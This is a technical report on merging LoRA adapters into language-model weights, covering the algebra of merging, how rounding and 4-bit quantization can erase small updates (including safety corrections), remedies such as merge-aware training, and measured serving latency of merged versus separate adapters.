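# Merging fine-tuned adapters into base model weights: speed, modularity and safety

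## What an adapter is and what merging does

An adapter is a small set of trained weights that changes how a large neural network behaves without changing the network's own weights. The most common kind for language models is the low-rank adapter, or LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which Hu, Shen and colleagues at Microsoft introduced in *LoRA* (2021). Engineers can keep an adapter as a separate file, which the server applies during every computation, or merge it, which means adding it to the model's weights once and storing the result. A merged model needs no extra computation or special software, while a separate adapter is easier to swap, remove and examine. Most models that people adapt have already been trained to refuse harmful requests, and that training might or might not survive the adapter, the merging, or both.

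### Weight matrices and the cost of changing them

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. Most of its computation consists of multiplying these vectors by large tables of numbers called weight matrices. If the vector x has 4096 entries and the matrix W has 4096 rows and 4096 columns, the product Wx is another vector of 4096 entries, each a weighted sum of all the entries of x. Training sets the weights, and everything the model can do, from grammar to refusing a request, depends on them.

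Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller, more specialised set of examples. Full fine-tuning may change every weight, which takes a lot of memory even when the new dataset is small. For each weight, the training computer must also hold a gradient (how much, and in which direction, a change to that weight would alter the error) and the running averages that the training algorithm uses to work out its next step, often at higher precision than the weight itself. According to Thinking Machines Lab's September 2025 article *LoRA Without Regret*, full fine-tuning usually takes about ten times as many accelerator chips as running the same model. Each fully fine-tuned version is also a complete copy of the model, so a hundred versions of GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights and takes up 350 GB, fill 35 TB.

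### Two thin matrices

LoRA leaves W frozen and trains two much smaller matrices, A and B, beside it. Their scaled product is the update, and the layer behaves as though its weight matrix were

W′ = W + sBA

Here s is a fixed scaling factor, which Hu and colleagues set to α/r, where α is a constant the user chooses and r is the rank. If W is 4096 by 4096, then A is r by 4096 and B is 4096 by r. Multiplying x by A therefore reduces 4096 numbers to r, and multiplying the result by B expands it back to 4096. Each row of A picks out one pattern in the input, and the matching column of B determines how the output shifts when that pattern is present. At rank 16, the adapter can respond to sixteen such patterns in this layer.

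The full matrix has 4096 × 4096 = 16,777,216 weights. A rank-16 adapter for it has 16 × (4096 + 4096) = 131,072 weights, or 0.78% as many. The product BA is also a 4096 × 4096 matrix, but its 16.8 million entries are all computed from those 131,072 weights.

Training starts with random values in A and zeros in B, so the update is initially zero and the adapted model starts out identical to the original. Because W never changes, training needs no gradients or running averages for it. Hu and colleagues cut the memory needed to fine-tune GPT-3 from 1.2 TB to 350 GB. With rank 4 and only two kinds of matrix adapted, each adapter took 35 MB on disk, so a hundred adapters and the shared model took about 354 GB. LoRA saves less computation than memory. Full fine-tuning does three computations with each matrix per step: the output, the error signal sent back to earlier layers, and the gradient of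 W. LoRA skips the last and adds a little work for A and B, which leaves slightly more than two thirds of the computation by Thinking Machines Lab's count.

How well such a small update works compared with full fine-tuning depends on how much the model has to learn. In Thinking Machines Lab's experiments with ranks from 1 to 512, LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium instruction datasets if the adapter covered all the layers. In reinforcement learning (training on a reward for good answers), it did so even at rank 1. LoRA fell behind when the dataset held more information than the adapter could store. *How Are Multi-Adapter LLM Serving Systems Evaluated?* (Kliukovkin, 2026) collected the settings of 7,051 public adapters for seven widely used models and found a modest median rank of 16. Three quarters of the adapters changed all seven main weight matrices in each block of the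 model. For a model with 8 billion weights, the median adapter file was 160 MiB, compared with roughly 16 GB for the model itself.

### One layer, computed two ways

With a separate adapter, the server multiplies x by the untouched W, multiplies x by A and the result by B, scales that, and adds the two vectors:

Wx + sB(Ax)

With a merged adapter, somebody has already computed W + sBA and stored it in place of W, and the server does a single multiplication:

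(W + sBA)x

The two expressions are equal because matrix multiplication distributes over addition, so (W + sBA)x is Wx + sBAx, and multiplying B by A first gives the same result as multiplying A by x first. For a rank-1 example, let W have the rows (2, 0) and (1, 3), A be the row (1, −1), B be the column (1, 2), s be 0.5, and the input x be (4, 2).

- **Separate:** Wx is (8, 10). Ax is 4 − 2 = 2, B turns this into (2, 4), and scaling by 0.5 gives (1, 2). The sum is (9, 12).
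- **Merged:** sBA has the rows (0.5, −0.5) and (1, −1), so W + sBA has the rows (2.5, −0.5) and (2, 2). Multiplying by x gives (10 − 1, 8 + 4), which is again (9, 12).

In exact arithmetic, merging does not change the model's answers, safe or unsafe. It only moves some computation from run time to an earlier step. The merged matrix has the same dimensions as the original, so running it takes as much computation as running the original, while keeping the adapter separate adds r(4096 + 4096) multiplications per token for each adapted 4096 × 4096 matrix. If merged and separate adapters behave differently, the most likely cause is rounding, because computers store weights with few digits. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) reports that merged and separate versions of the same adapters did not always produce the same answers.

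### Three operations under one name

"Merging" is a confusing term because researchers use it for at least three different things. Two of these meanings appear a few paragraphs apart in *LoRA*, the manual page for Hugging Face's adapter library PEFT.

From here on, "merging" means adding one adapter to its base model, as described above. In PEFT, the function `merge_and_unload` does this and drops the adapter from memory.

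Combining adapters means adding their updates together, usually with a weight on each. If adapter 1 has the update s₁B₁A₁ and adapter 2 has s₂B₂A₂, the combined update is λ₁s₁B₁A₁ + λ₂s₂B₂A₂. Hugging Face's example uses weights of 0.7 and 0.3. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) points out that averaging the A and B matrices separately and then multiplying the averages gives a different result from averaging the updates. With equal weights, each adapter's own update comes through at a quarter of its strength instead of half, and the rest consists of the cross products B₁A₂ and B₂A₁, which nobody trained for any task.

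Models can also be merged without adapters, by averaging all their weights. *Model soups* (2022) made this method well known by averaging several fully fine-tuned versions of one model, which often gave a better model than any single version. Developers now use it in pretraining too. The base model in *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) is a weighted average of the last six snapshots from its training run. In *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), Song and Zheng explain that the averaged models need a common ancestor because networks trained from different random starts arrange their internal units in different orders, so averaging their weights mixes unrelated parts.

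The last two operations, combining adapters and averaging whole models, are algebraically similar. Subtracting the common starting weights from each fine-tuned model gives an update, and these updates can be summed just as those of adapters are. *Making Models Unmergeable via Scaling-Sensitive Loss Landscape* (2026) treats both this way. Both operations are meant to produce a model that behaves differently from any of its ingredients, whereas merging a single adapter is supposed to leave the adapted model's behaviour unchanged. A finding that a combination of adapters damaged a model's refusals is therefore not evidence that merging one adapter does so. Combining adapters still matters for safety, since two adapters that each leave refusals intact might not do so together. This report therefore covers combining adapters below but leaves out averaging whole models.

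### How computers store weights

A number format fixes how many bits each weight takes and which values those bits can represent. The formats used for language models work like scientific notation, with one bit for the sign, some for the exponent (the rough size of the number) and some for the fraction (its exact digits). BF16, the usual format for training, has 8 exponent bits and 7 fraction bits. Seven fraction bits divide the range between one power of two and the next into 128 equal steps, so neighbouring values are 1/128 apart between 1 and 2, and 1/8192 apart between 1/64 and 1/32, where many model weights fall. This gap is the rounding step, and a number that falls inside it is rounded to the nearer end.

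Quantization means storing weights in a format with fewer bits, which saves memory and, on chips built for it, time. The 4-bit formats MXFP4 and NVFP4 can store only zero and plus or minus 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, so each short block of weights shares a scale, a number that multiplies these values to fit the block. MXFP4 allows only powers of two as scales, while NVFP4, from the chip maker NVIDIA, uses smaller blocks and finer scales. *Is 4 Bits Enough for EEG Sleep Staging?* (2026) gives the bit counts in the table, and the sizes are calculated from them.

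| Format | Exponent and fraction bits | Shared scale | Bits per weight, with block scales | One 4096 × 4096 matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 8 and 7 | none | 16 | 33.6 MB |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 4 and 3 | usually one for a large group of weights | about 8 | 16.8 MB |
| NVFP4 | 2 and 1 | one per 16 weights, plus one per matrix | 4.5 | 9.4 MB |
| MXFP4 | 2 and 1 | one per 32 weights | 4.25 | 8.9 MB |

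Separate adapters usually stay in 16-bit precision even when the base model is stored in 8 or 4 bits. Merging into a quantized model rounds the sum W + sBA to the base model's coarser set of values, which can erase part of a small update.

### Prefill and decoding

A model answers a request in two phases. In prefill, the server passes all the prompt's tokens through each weight matrix together, because they are already known. In decoding, it produces the answer one token at a time, and each new token requires another pass through all the layers. Servers make these passes more efficient by batching, or running many users' requests through the same weights at once.

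A separate adapter slows decoding because it adds small multiplications at every step. The arithmetic is slight, but the chip has to launch extra operations and wait for them, and this delay does not shrink when the base model uses a smaller number format. *EpiLoRA* (Tran and Yu, 2026) reports that, on one NVIDIA chip, a single adapter added 16% to the latency of a BF16 model and 43% to that of the same model in NVFP4.

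### Which model is the base model

Developers build a chat model in stages. Pretraining on a very large body of text yields a pretrained model, which continues text fluently but does not consistently follow or decline instructions. Instruction tuning then trains it to answer requests. Safety tuning trains it on examples and ratings of good conduct, such as refusing to help with a weapon or keeping a correct answer when the user hints at a wrong one. The resulting behavior is stored in the same weight matrices as the model's other abilities, and an adapter modifies those matrices.

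In this report, as is usual in work on adapters, "base model" means whatever model an adapter was trained on. Some writers reserve the term for a model that has only been through pretraining, which this report calls a "pretrained model". The base model for an adapter has very often been through every stage of training. Of the seven base models in Kliukovkin's census, four have "Instruct" in their names, and the other three, from Alibaba's Qwen3 series, have also had chat training. Someone who merges an adapter into a base model is therefore usually overwriting weights that a developer has already tuned for safety.

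### What each choice gives up

Merging an adapter produces a single ordinary model file that runs at the base model's speed and, as *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging* (2026) notes, works directly with serving software written for standard models. A separate adapter cannot run without its exact base model, which, as the hosting company Fireworks warns customers in *Understanding LoRA performance*, may differ from the public weights. But separate adapters are more flexible. One copy of the base model can serve many adapters in the same batch, and an operator can replace a faulty adapter by loading another small file or return to the base model by switching the adapter off. A separate adapter is also easier to inspect, because a reviewer can confirm that the base weights match the developer's release, examine the update by itself, and run the same test with the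 adapter on and off. With only a merged file, the reviewer has to obtain the original base model before seeing what changed. In *A Note on LoRA*, Fomenko, Yu and colleagues (2024) at Microsoft report that they rarely merged in production unless a service was extremely sensitive to delay and ran the same model on a large number of chips.

In the original LoRA paper, Hu and colleagues proposed storing W + BA for deployment, with no added latency, and switching tasks by subtracting BA to recover W and then adding another adapter's B′A′. They called this a quick operation with very little memory overhead, but noted that once an adapter is merged into W, requests that need different adapters cannot easily share a batch. PEFT provides `merge_adapter` and `unmerge_adapter` for adding and subtracting adapters. Subtraction requires keeping B and A, and it recovers W exactly only if no rounding has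 occurred.

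## Calculation and weight measurements: how much of an adapter survives rounding

The equality between (W + sBA)x and Wx + sB(Ax) holds for exact numbers, but a model file holds rounded ones. What a merged file actually contains is

W′ = Q(W + sBA)

where Q rounds every entry to the nearest value that the file's number format can store. A separate adapter escapes this step. A and B keep their own small values in their own file, and a floating-point format stores 0.00001 with about as much relative precision as it stores 0.02. The trouble starts when someone adds a very small number to a much larger one and has room for only a few digits of the sum.

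### Rounding a single weight

Near 0.02, BF16 values are 1/8192 apart, or about 0.000122. The closest value to 0.02 is 164/8192, or 0.0200195, and the next one up is 0.0201416. Adding an update of 0.00001 to a weight stored as 0.0200195 gives 0.0200295, which rounds back to 0.0200195, so the update is lost. An update of 0.00007 is slightly more than half a step, so the sum, 0.0200895, rounds up to 0.0201416. The stored weight therefore changes by 0.000122, which is 74% more than the update.

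Whether an update survives therefore depends on the size of the weight it changes. *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates* (Singh, 2026) states that in BF16, neighbouring values around a weight w are between |w|/256 and |w|/128 apart, so any update smaller than |w|/512 disappears. Around 0.0005, the step between values is only 0.0000038, so the same update of 0.00001 is 2.6 steps, which rounds to 3, and it survives nearly intact. An update of a given size is thus more likely to survive on a small weight, whether or not that weight matters for the new behaviour.

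Singh studied a harsher form of the problem in robot-control models, where popular training software rounds the weights to BF16 after every training step. Each tiny change can then be rounded away before the next one adds to it. At a low learning rate (which controls how far each step moves the weights), keeping a 32-bit copy of the weights raised one model's success rate on simulated tasks from 5.1% to 80.9%. The training error fell in both cases, so the difference was not visible in the training log. Adapter training is less exposed because A and B add up the changes from all the steps and merging rounds only the total, though the total can still be too small to survive rounding.

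### A very small adapter on a 120-billion-weight model

In *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks*, Sandha, Bansal and Sundararajan (2026) of Abacus.AI measured how much of a whole adapter is lost to rounding. They adapted Nemotron-3.5, an NVIDIA model with 120 billion weights. They kept the update small because they wanted to correct a few of the model's bad habits as a coding agent, such as repeating a command that had already failed, without changing its reasoning. The median entry of their rank-32 update was 1.5% of a BF16 rounding step. Only 2.6% of the entries reached half a step, so the merge left more than 97% of the adapted weights unchanged.

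The usual measure of an update's total size is its norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The trained update had a norm of 0.123, compared with about 1,354 for the weights it modified. After merging, the stored weights differed from the base by a norm of 0.042, or 34% of the trained update's norm. A third of the norm can remain even though rounding removed 97% of the entries, because the surviving entries were the largest relative to their rounding steps and rounding enlarged many of them to a full step.

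The 34% figure overstates how much of the update survived, because it counts any change to the stored weights, intended or not. The cosine similarity between the trained update and the change in the stored weights was about 0.26, where 1 means the two point in the same direction and 0 means they are unrelated. Multiplying 0.34 by 0.26 shows that roughly 9% of the update survived along its own direction.

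NVIDIA also publishes a smaller version of the model that mixes FP8 and NVFP4. FP8 has four fewer fraction bits than BF16, so its steps are 16 times as large at the same magnitude, and NVFP4's steps are even larger. When Sandha and colleagues merged the same adapter into this version, 7% of the norm remained. The table gives their results for each of the three kinds of weights the adapter changed. Mamba layers process text by updating a running summary of it, and shared experts are sub-networks that every token passes through.

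| Adapted weights | Norm kept in the BF16 version | Format in the mixed version | Norm kept in the mixed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 34% | FP8 | 12% |
| Mamba input | 32% | FP8 | 8% |
| Shared experts | 37% | NVFP4 | 0% |
| All | 34% | mixed | 7% |

None of the 4-bit codes in the shared experts changed. Even an entry in the adapter's update that was larger than 99.9% of the others was less than 1% of the half step required to change a code.

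To see whether such losses affect what a model can do, Sandha and colleagues trained two adapters on the same examples, in the same order, with the same learning rate and objective. One was a standard adapter, which they merged at the end. They trained the other on the rounded weights, so that the training error already reflected the rounding. The weight measurements of the two merged models were nearly identical, with both keeping 34% of their update's norm and having a cosine similarity of 0.26. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks for agents, the standard adapter scored 63.5 and the one trained on rounded weights scored 69.1. NVIDIA reports 60.7 for the base model, but the base scored 63.3 on Abacus.AI's own set-up, so in a like-for-like comparison the merged standard adapter was barely better than the base. On SWE-bench Verified, which uses real software bugs, the standard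 adapter scored 70.5, against 71.1 for the base and 72.3 for the adapter trained on rounded weights.

The weight measurements are hard to dispute, but the benchmark difference has more than one possible cause. Sandha and colleagues give no benchmark score for the standard adapter before merging, so it may have had little gain to lose. Training also simulated the 8-bit arithmetic in the server's attention layers for the other adapter, but not for the standard one. On a smaller model, leaving out this simulation removed more than half of an adapter's gain. The comparison does show that two merged models can be equally far from the base model and still behave differently.

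The failure is also easy to miss, because the merge runs without an error and the resulting file loads and serves normally. A developer who merged a small safety correction this way could end up distributing something close to the uncorrected model.

### Why larger updates survive better

Rounding changes a number by at most half the gap between adjacent representable values. That is enough to erase an update a tenth the size of the gap, but for an update ten times the gap, the error is at most 5%. Sandha and colleagues found that more of their adapter survived merging as training progressed. Merging after 5 training steps kept 7% of its norm, compared with 34% after 100 steps and 38% at the end of training, after 158 steps.

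Their adapter is an extreme case. Its peak learning rate was 0.0000006, several hundred times lower than the 0.0002 to 0.0005 that Singh found in five sets of adapter training code. The final update was less than 0.01% of the size of the weights. Most adapters in public collections probably lose less in BF16 than this one did.

Sahai, Raj and Srivastava (2026), in *Lost in the bf16 Cast*, found the same dependence in a different kind of model, which stores each weight as a code (−1, 0 or +1) multiplied by a scale. Developers fine-tune a hidden, more precise copy of the weights, and a stored code changes when the hidden weight crosses a threshold. The published export tools first convert the hidden copy to BF16. For one model trained at a very low learning rate, that conversion reversed 96.3% of the new nonzero codes, and accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 58.8% to 0.8%. Much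 of the drop came from answers in the wrong format, since accuracy after conversion was 47.1% when the scorer accepted the last number in the answer. At a learning rate 160 times as high, the conversion reversed 0.6% of the codes and made no measurable difference to accuracy.

But making every update larger is a poor general fix. The high-rate model in that experiment survived its export, but it solved only 15.8% of the problems even before export. Sandha and colleagues saw a milder decline. Of four checkpoints from their run, the one after 100 steps solved the most Terminal-Bench tasks, and the later checkpoints, which had larger updates, solved fewer.

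### Merging into a model that is already in 4 bits

Many developers now release models in 4-bit form. To merge an adapter into such a model, one must dequantize the weights (multiply the codes by their block scales to get ordinary numbers), add sBA, and requantize (choose new codes and scales for the sum). In *Scale-QLoRA*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this procedure on a Llama model with 8 billion weights in NVFP4, using Banking77, a task that involves sorting bank customers' questions into 77 categories. Accuracy was 93.0% with the adapter kept separate and 55.6% after the merge, not far above the base model's 49.2%. On a Qwen model with 30 billion weights, the merged model scored 69.5%, almost the same as the base model's 69.6%.

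Rounding a merged model to 4 bits can erase the adapter's update because a quantizer picks the storable block of weights closest to its target. Here the target is W + Δ, where W is a block of base weights and Δ is the update to it. W came from a 4-bit file, so it is itself storable, and choosing it leaves an error of ‖Δ‖, the norm of the update. Any other storable block differs from W by some amount D and leaves an error of ‖Δ − D‖, which is at least ‖D‖ − ‖Δ‖. If every alternative is more than 2‖Δ‖ away from W, then W is the closest block, and the quantizer returns the base weights without the update. Rounding noise alone does not explain this loss, since the base model was also rounded to 4 bits.

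With a block scale of 0.01, for example, the code 4 stands for 0.04, and the neighbouring codes 3 and 6 stand for 0.03 and 0.06. An update of 0.0001 makes the target 0.0401. Keeping code 4 leaves an error of 0.0001, while code 3, the best alternative, leaves an error of 0.0101. The quantizer may change the block's scale instead, but this moves all sixteen weights at once, usually by far more than the update does. Li and colleagues checked 140,000 blocks of the Llama model and found that in 99.4% of them, the unadapted block was the closest storable match to the adapted one.

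A quantizer with a smaller rounding error can therefore preserve less of the gain from fine-tuning. The table shows how much of the accuracy gained by fine-tuning remained after the merge, where 0% means a return to the base model's accuracy and 100% means no loss. Round-to-nearest sets each block's scale by a fixed rule and rounds the weights to it. The scale search tries many scales and keeps the one with the smallest error. AGNews tests how well a model sorts news articles by topic.

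| Model and format | Task | Round-to-nearest | Scale search | GPTQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, NVFP4 | Banking77 | 15% | 13% | 94% |
| Qwen 30B, NVFP4 | Banking77 | −1% | 0% | 96% |
| gpt-oss 120B, MXFP4 | AGNews | 86% | 9% | 97% |
| gpt-oss 120B, MXFP4 | Banking77 | 96% | 3% | 100% |

The high round-to-nearest figures for MXFP4 look like an exception, and Li and colleagues traced them to the format's power-of-two scales. The rule picks the smallest scale that fits the block's largest weight. If that weight is already at the highest code, even a tiny increase doubles the scale, and all 32 weights in the block are rounded again. The adapter triggered this in 30.2% of the blocks of OpenAI's gpt-oss 120B. When Li and colleagues applied the merge to those blocks alone, the model scored 89.6% on AGNews, about the same as with the full merge. Applying it to all the other blocks instead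 gave 74.7%, against 74.6% for the base. The adapter survived because this crude rule moved weights away from their old values. Most of that movement was unrelated to the update, but the model still performed well.

GPTQ succeeds for a different reason. It rounds the weights in turn, adjusting those not yet rounded to keep the layer's output correct on a set of sample inputs. Because it optimizes the output rather than the match to each weight, the base model is not its best solution. However, it needs suitable sample data, and in a model with hundreds of experts, some receive too little of that data for reliable corrections.

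Li and colleagues leave one discrepancy unexplained. On the Llama model, round-to-nearest moved the stored weights by only about 1% of the update's norm, but the merged model kept 15% to 24% of its accuracy gain on the three classification tasks. Weight measurements can show that a merge has lost most of an update, but they do not predict how much of the behaviour is lost.

### Why the order of merging and quantizing matters

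All the losses so far come from adding a small update to weights that already lie on the rounding grid, the set of values that the format can store. Suppose the grid is the whole numbers, so the rounding step is 1, and the update adds 0.1 to every weight. A weight of 7 becomes 7.1 and rounds back to 7. Every other weight also rounds back to its original value, so the stored change is zero.

Now suppose the base model is still in a more precise format, and someone merges the adapter before quantizing. The weights can then lie anywhere between whole numbers. A weight of 7.23 rounds to 7 with or without the update of 0.1, but a weight of 7.43 becomes 7.53 and rounds to 8 instead of 7. The update changes the rounded value of any weight whose fractional part lies between 0.4 and 0.5. If the weights are spread evenly, that is one in ten, and each of these changes by 1, so the average change is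 0.1, the same as the update.

The average update survives quantization, but with noise. Nine in ten weights don't change and one in ten changes by ten times the update, so the typical deviation for a single weight is 0.3, or three times the update. Much of this noise cancels when a layer adds up thousands of weights. With 4096 weights and inputs all equal to 1, the update should raise the sum by about 410, and the noise is plus or minus roughly 19. With an update of 0.001, however, the sum should rise by about 4, and the noise is plus or minus 2. Quantizing last therefore helps greatly with moderately small updates, but it cannot reliably preserve arbitrarily small ones.

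Measurements are consistent with this. *Audit at the Precision You Deploy* (2026) examined models that had picked up a preference from unrelated training data, and quantized them after fine-tuning. Two common methods, HQQ and NF4, preserved 99.8% and 99.4% of the update along its own direction but affected the preference in opposite ways. The paper links this difference to how closely the fine-tuned model's rounding errors matched those of its base. *DAQ* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), from a team at Tencent, reports that standard FP8 quantization damaged a model's trained style. The team restored the style by choosing scales that preserve the sign and direction of the fine-tuning update, instead of scales that reproduce the weights as closely as possible. Sandha and colleagues also cite earlier work by Zhang and others, in which 4-bit quantization undid small "unlearning" updates, which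 are meant to remove knowledge from a model. This matters for safety because developers may use unlearning to remove dangerous knowledge and test the model only before they quantize it.

Li and colleagues also argue that fine-tuning in 16 bits, merging and then quantizing must lose as much as their 4-bit merges did, because the last operation is the same. They did not measure this. Their explanation requires the base weights to lie on the 4-bit grid, so the argument holds for a 16-bit base dequantized from a 4-bit model, but not for an original 16-bit model, whose weights mostly lie between the 4-bit values.

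Merging before quantizing can still lose part of the update if the merged model is stored in BF16 in between. The weights of a BF16 base already lie on the BF16 grid, so small updates can be rounded away. Computing the sum in 32 bits and quantizing it directly avoids this extra loss.

### Remedies and what they cost

Merge-aware training, the method behind Abacus.AI's better-scoring adapter, computes W′ = Q(W + sBA) at every training step and runs the model on W′. A tiny change to A or B usually changes no stored weight, so rounding usually blocks the gradient. The method therefore calculates the gradients for A and B as though there were no rounding, which is called a straight-through estimator. A and B accumulate small changes in 32 bits. When the total change for a weight passes half a step, the stored weight jumps, and the next measurement of the training error includes the jump. Training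 adjusts the update until the part that survives rounding has the desired effect. The surviving share of the update was 34% with or without this method.

The method still requires some weights to change. In Sandha and colleagues' first attempt on the mixed FP8/NVFP4 model, none of the 4-bit experts' codes had changed after 105 steps. They then quadrupled the learning rate for the FP8 weights and removed the 4-bit experts from the adapter. The resulting model scored 1.2 points higher than its base on Terminal-Bench. Li and colleagues did not have this problem when training through NVFP4 at a learning rate about 80 times as high, and merging then lowered accuracy by at most 0.2 points.

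Training takes longer because the software must round every adapted weight at every step. On the Llama model, Li and colleagues measured 1.40 seconds per step, against 0.31 for a standard adapter. The result also depends on the rounding rule used in training. Requantizing the merged weights with Hugging Face's tool lowered Banking77 accuracy by about one point. A rule that always rounds toward zero lowered it to 0%, although Li and colleagues found no quantization tool in use that applies that rule. An adapter trained this way is also not interchangeable with its separate form, because training optimised the rounded sum.

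**Adapting only the block scales.** Li and colleagues' own method, Scale-QLoRA, leaves the 4-bit codes unchanged and trains a low-rank correction to the block scales. If a block has the codes 4, 1 and −2 and a scale of 0.01, its weights are 0.04, 0.01 and −0.02, and raising the scale by 10% makes them 0.044, 0.011 and −0.022. The scales are 8-bit numbers, so the method also rounds them during training. Merging then stores exactly the scales used in training, without further rounding. The merged Llama model scored 93.7% on Banking77, the same as before the merge. When Li and colleagues left out the rounding during training, merging lowered the score by 27.5 points.

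A scale correction can stretch or shrink a block of weights, but it cannot change the sign of one weight or its size relative to the others in the block. This limit did not measurably lower accuracy in most tests. Training was less stable, however, and two runs of the same method scored 70.2% and 51.8% on a task that required the model to write database queries. The correction also works only for the scale format it was trained for, and moving one from NVFP4's scales to powers of two lowered the score by 13 points. Someone who already has an ordinary adapter would have to train again, because when Li and colleagues converted a finished weight update into scale changes, they recovered less than half of its gain. A training step took 0.36 seconds, close to the standard time. The merge is reversible because the codes never change.

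An operator can dequantize a 4-bit model, merge the adapter, and keep the result in 16 bits. This preserved accuracy in Li and colleagues' test, but the Llama model grew from 5.6 to 15.0 GiB, losing the size advantage of a 4-bit model. Stochastic rounding takes less space. It rounds 7.1 up to 8 one time in ten and down to 7 otherwise, which preserves the adapter's change on average, even for weights that started exactly on the rounding grid. Sandha and colleagues did not test this method, and they object that it produces a model that nobody has trained or evaluated. The operator could evaluate the merged model, but would have to do so again each time the weights were randomly rounded.

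The last option is to keep the adapter separate instead of merging it. In *Sol-H3*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) chose this for a video-generation model at NVIDIA after finding that 86% to 94% of the nonzero updates in six of its weight matrices would round back to the original BF16 values. Their software computes the base and the adapter separately and adds the results inside the next operation, which avoids an extra write to memory and read back, but it still has to do the adapter's extra multiplications.

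An adapter kept separate from the base model can also lose precision. Many servers round the base's output Wx to BF16 before adding the adapter's contribution. The rounded output lies on the BF16 grid, so a small contribution can be rounded away, just as a small update can be in a merged weight. Sandha and colleagues found that this reduced the adapter to between 0.4 and 0.5 of its intended strength on a small development model. Software can also leave out parts of an adapter. With an earlier adapter for the 120-billion-weight model, their serving engine ignored 80 of the 232 adapted matrices and reported no error.

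## Timing measurements: merged and separate adapters

Merging can lose part of an adapter, so it matters how much time it saves. Developers using standard serving software have measured decoding slowdowns of 16% to 63% when they kept one adapter separate. Judging by the arithmetic alone, the slowdown should be close to zero, because a rank-16 adapter adds only 0.78% to the multiplications for a 4096 × 4096 matrix.

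### Why so little arithmetic takes so long

When a server decodes an answer for one user, it multiplies each weight matrix by a single vector for each token. Each weight is used only once per token, and fetching it from memory takes much longer than multiplying it. The time for a layer therefore depends mainly on how many bytes of weights the chip reads.

An adapter adds very few bytes, but it also adds separate operations that have to run in order. The server needs Ax before it can multiply by B, and it needs both BAx and Wx before it can add them. For each operation, the chip has to launch the work, spread it over its processors and wait for the last one to finish. These fixed delays take up most of an operation's time when there is almost nothing to compute.

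In November 2026, Tran and Yu published timings of these delays for Qwen3-8B, an Alibaba model with 8 billion weights. Serving software groups the seven main matrices of each layer into four multiplications. With FP8 weights on an NVIDIA H200 chip, the four multiplications took 104 microseconds for one token, and a rank-64 adapter added 57. Computing Ax for all four took 49 microseconds at rank 16 and 52 at rank 128, only 6% longer for eight times the work. Launching an empty operation four times took 13 microseconds.

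Because the delay is nearly fixed, it becomes a larger share of the total whenever the base model gets faster. For example, Tran and Yu measured increases of 16% for the BF16 model, 26% for FP8 and 43% for NVFP4. They tested a rank-64 adapter with one request at a time, using the popular open-source serving engine vLLM at its default settings on part of a chip from NVIDIA's newer Blackwell generation.

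A constant delay would produce this pattern. Suppose a token takes 100 units of time on the BF16 model and the adapter adds 16. If FP8 cuts the base model's time to 62 units and NVFP4 cuts it to 37, the same 16 units add 26% and 43% to those times.

Faster memory, like smaller weights, increases the relative overhead of a separate adapter. With better-tuned adapter operations and an FP8 base, one adapter added 42% to the time of a layer on an H100 and 55% on an H200, which has faster memory. The relative overhead is lower in larger models, because doubling both dimensions of W quadruples its size but only doubles the sizes of A and B. On one H200, a separate adapter added 21% to the time per token for a Qwen model with 72 billion weights, compared with roughly 45% for the 8-billion-weight model.

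### Hiding the adapter behind the main multiplication

By default, vLLM computes Wx, writes it to memory, computes Ax, multiplies that by B, and then reads Wx back to add the adapter's contribution. It can also run the adapter alongside the main multiplication, as NVIDIA's engine TensorRT-LLM does. Even then, another operation must read Wx back from memory, add the adapter's contribution and write the sum.

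Tran and Yu's system, EpiLoRA, makes use of the fact that the main multiplication doesn't need Ax until the very end, when it writes out its result. EpiLoRA launches the computation of Ax first and starts the main multiplication almost immediately, so that the chip reads W while it is still computing Ax. Just before writing, the main multiplication waits for Ax if necessary, adds the adapter's contribution, and writes the sum once. The extra time is approximately

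t_end + max(0, t_A − t_W)

where t_A is the time to compute Ax, t_W is the time the main multiplication spends reading and multiplying W, and t_end is the extra work in the final step. With rank-64 adapters on an H100, t_A was between 10 and 18 microseconds and t_W between 17 and 51, depending on the matrix. Ax was ready in time for every full-size matrix they measured, and at most 2.1 microseconds of its computation remained visible.

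This cut the time the adapter adds on the H100 from 53 to 12 microseconds per layer. The final step, which still multiplies by B and adds the result, takes about 10 of the remaining 12. The table gives the time per token for the whole model, with one request at a time and FP8 weights. A model with a merged adapter runs at the speed in the "no adapter" column.

| Serving software on an H100 | No adapter | One separate adapter | Added |
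|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, adapter run alongside | 4.39 ms | 6.52 ms | 49% |
| SGLang | 5.10 ms | 8.23 ms | 61% |
| TensorRT-LLM | 4.60 ms | 7.50 ms | 63% |
| EpiLoRA | 4.39 ms | 4.92 ms | 12% |

The table slightly overstates EpiLoRA's advantage, because vLLM took 6.02 ms once Tran and Yu had tuned its adapter operations for the model. They also ran the comparison themselves, on their own system, but they report the cases where it gains little. On an L40S, a slower chip, EpiLoRA took 13.95 ms per token and tuned vLLM took 14.05 ms. The overlap works only when the server is processing at most 32 tokens at once, which rules out most prefill and busy servers. It also works less well when several chips share a model, because each chip has less of W to read and therefore less time to hide Ax. Up to 5.7 microseconds per multiplication remained unhidden.

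Changing the order of these operations can also change the model's answers, because each order rounds differently. Tran and Yu checked 16 prompts on an H100. Each alternative way of running the adapter within vLLM produced different text from the default on 5 to 9 of them, and EpiLoRA differed on at most one more. Average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks did not change measurably. Still, two servers running the same separate adapter can produce different text, so there is no single reference output against which to compare a merged model.

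### Prefill

Prefill spreads the fixed delays over hundreds or thousands of tokens. Scale-QLoRA (Li and colleagues) reports that a separate adapter added 5.6% to prefill latency and 24% to decoding latency. These figures come from a single run at one batch setting, and the paper explicitly declines to generalise from them.

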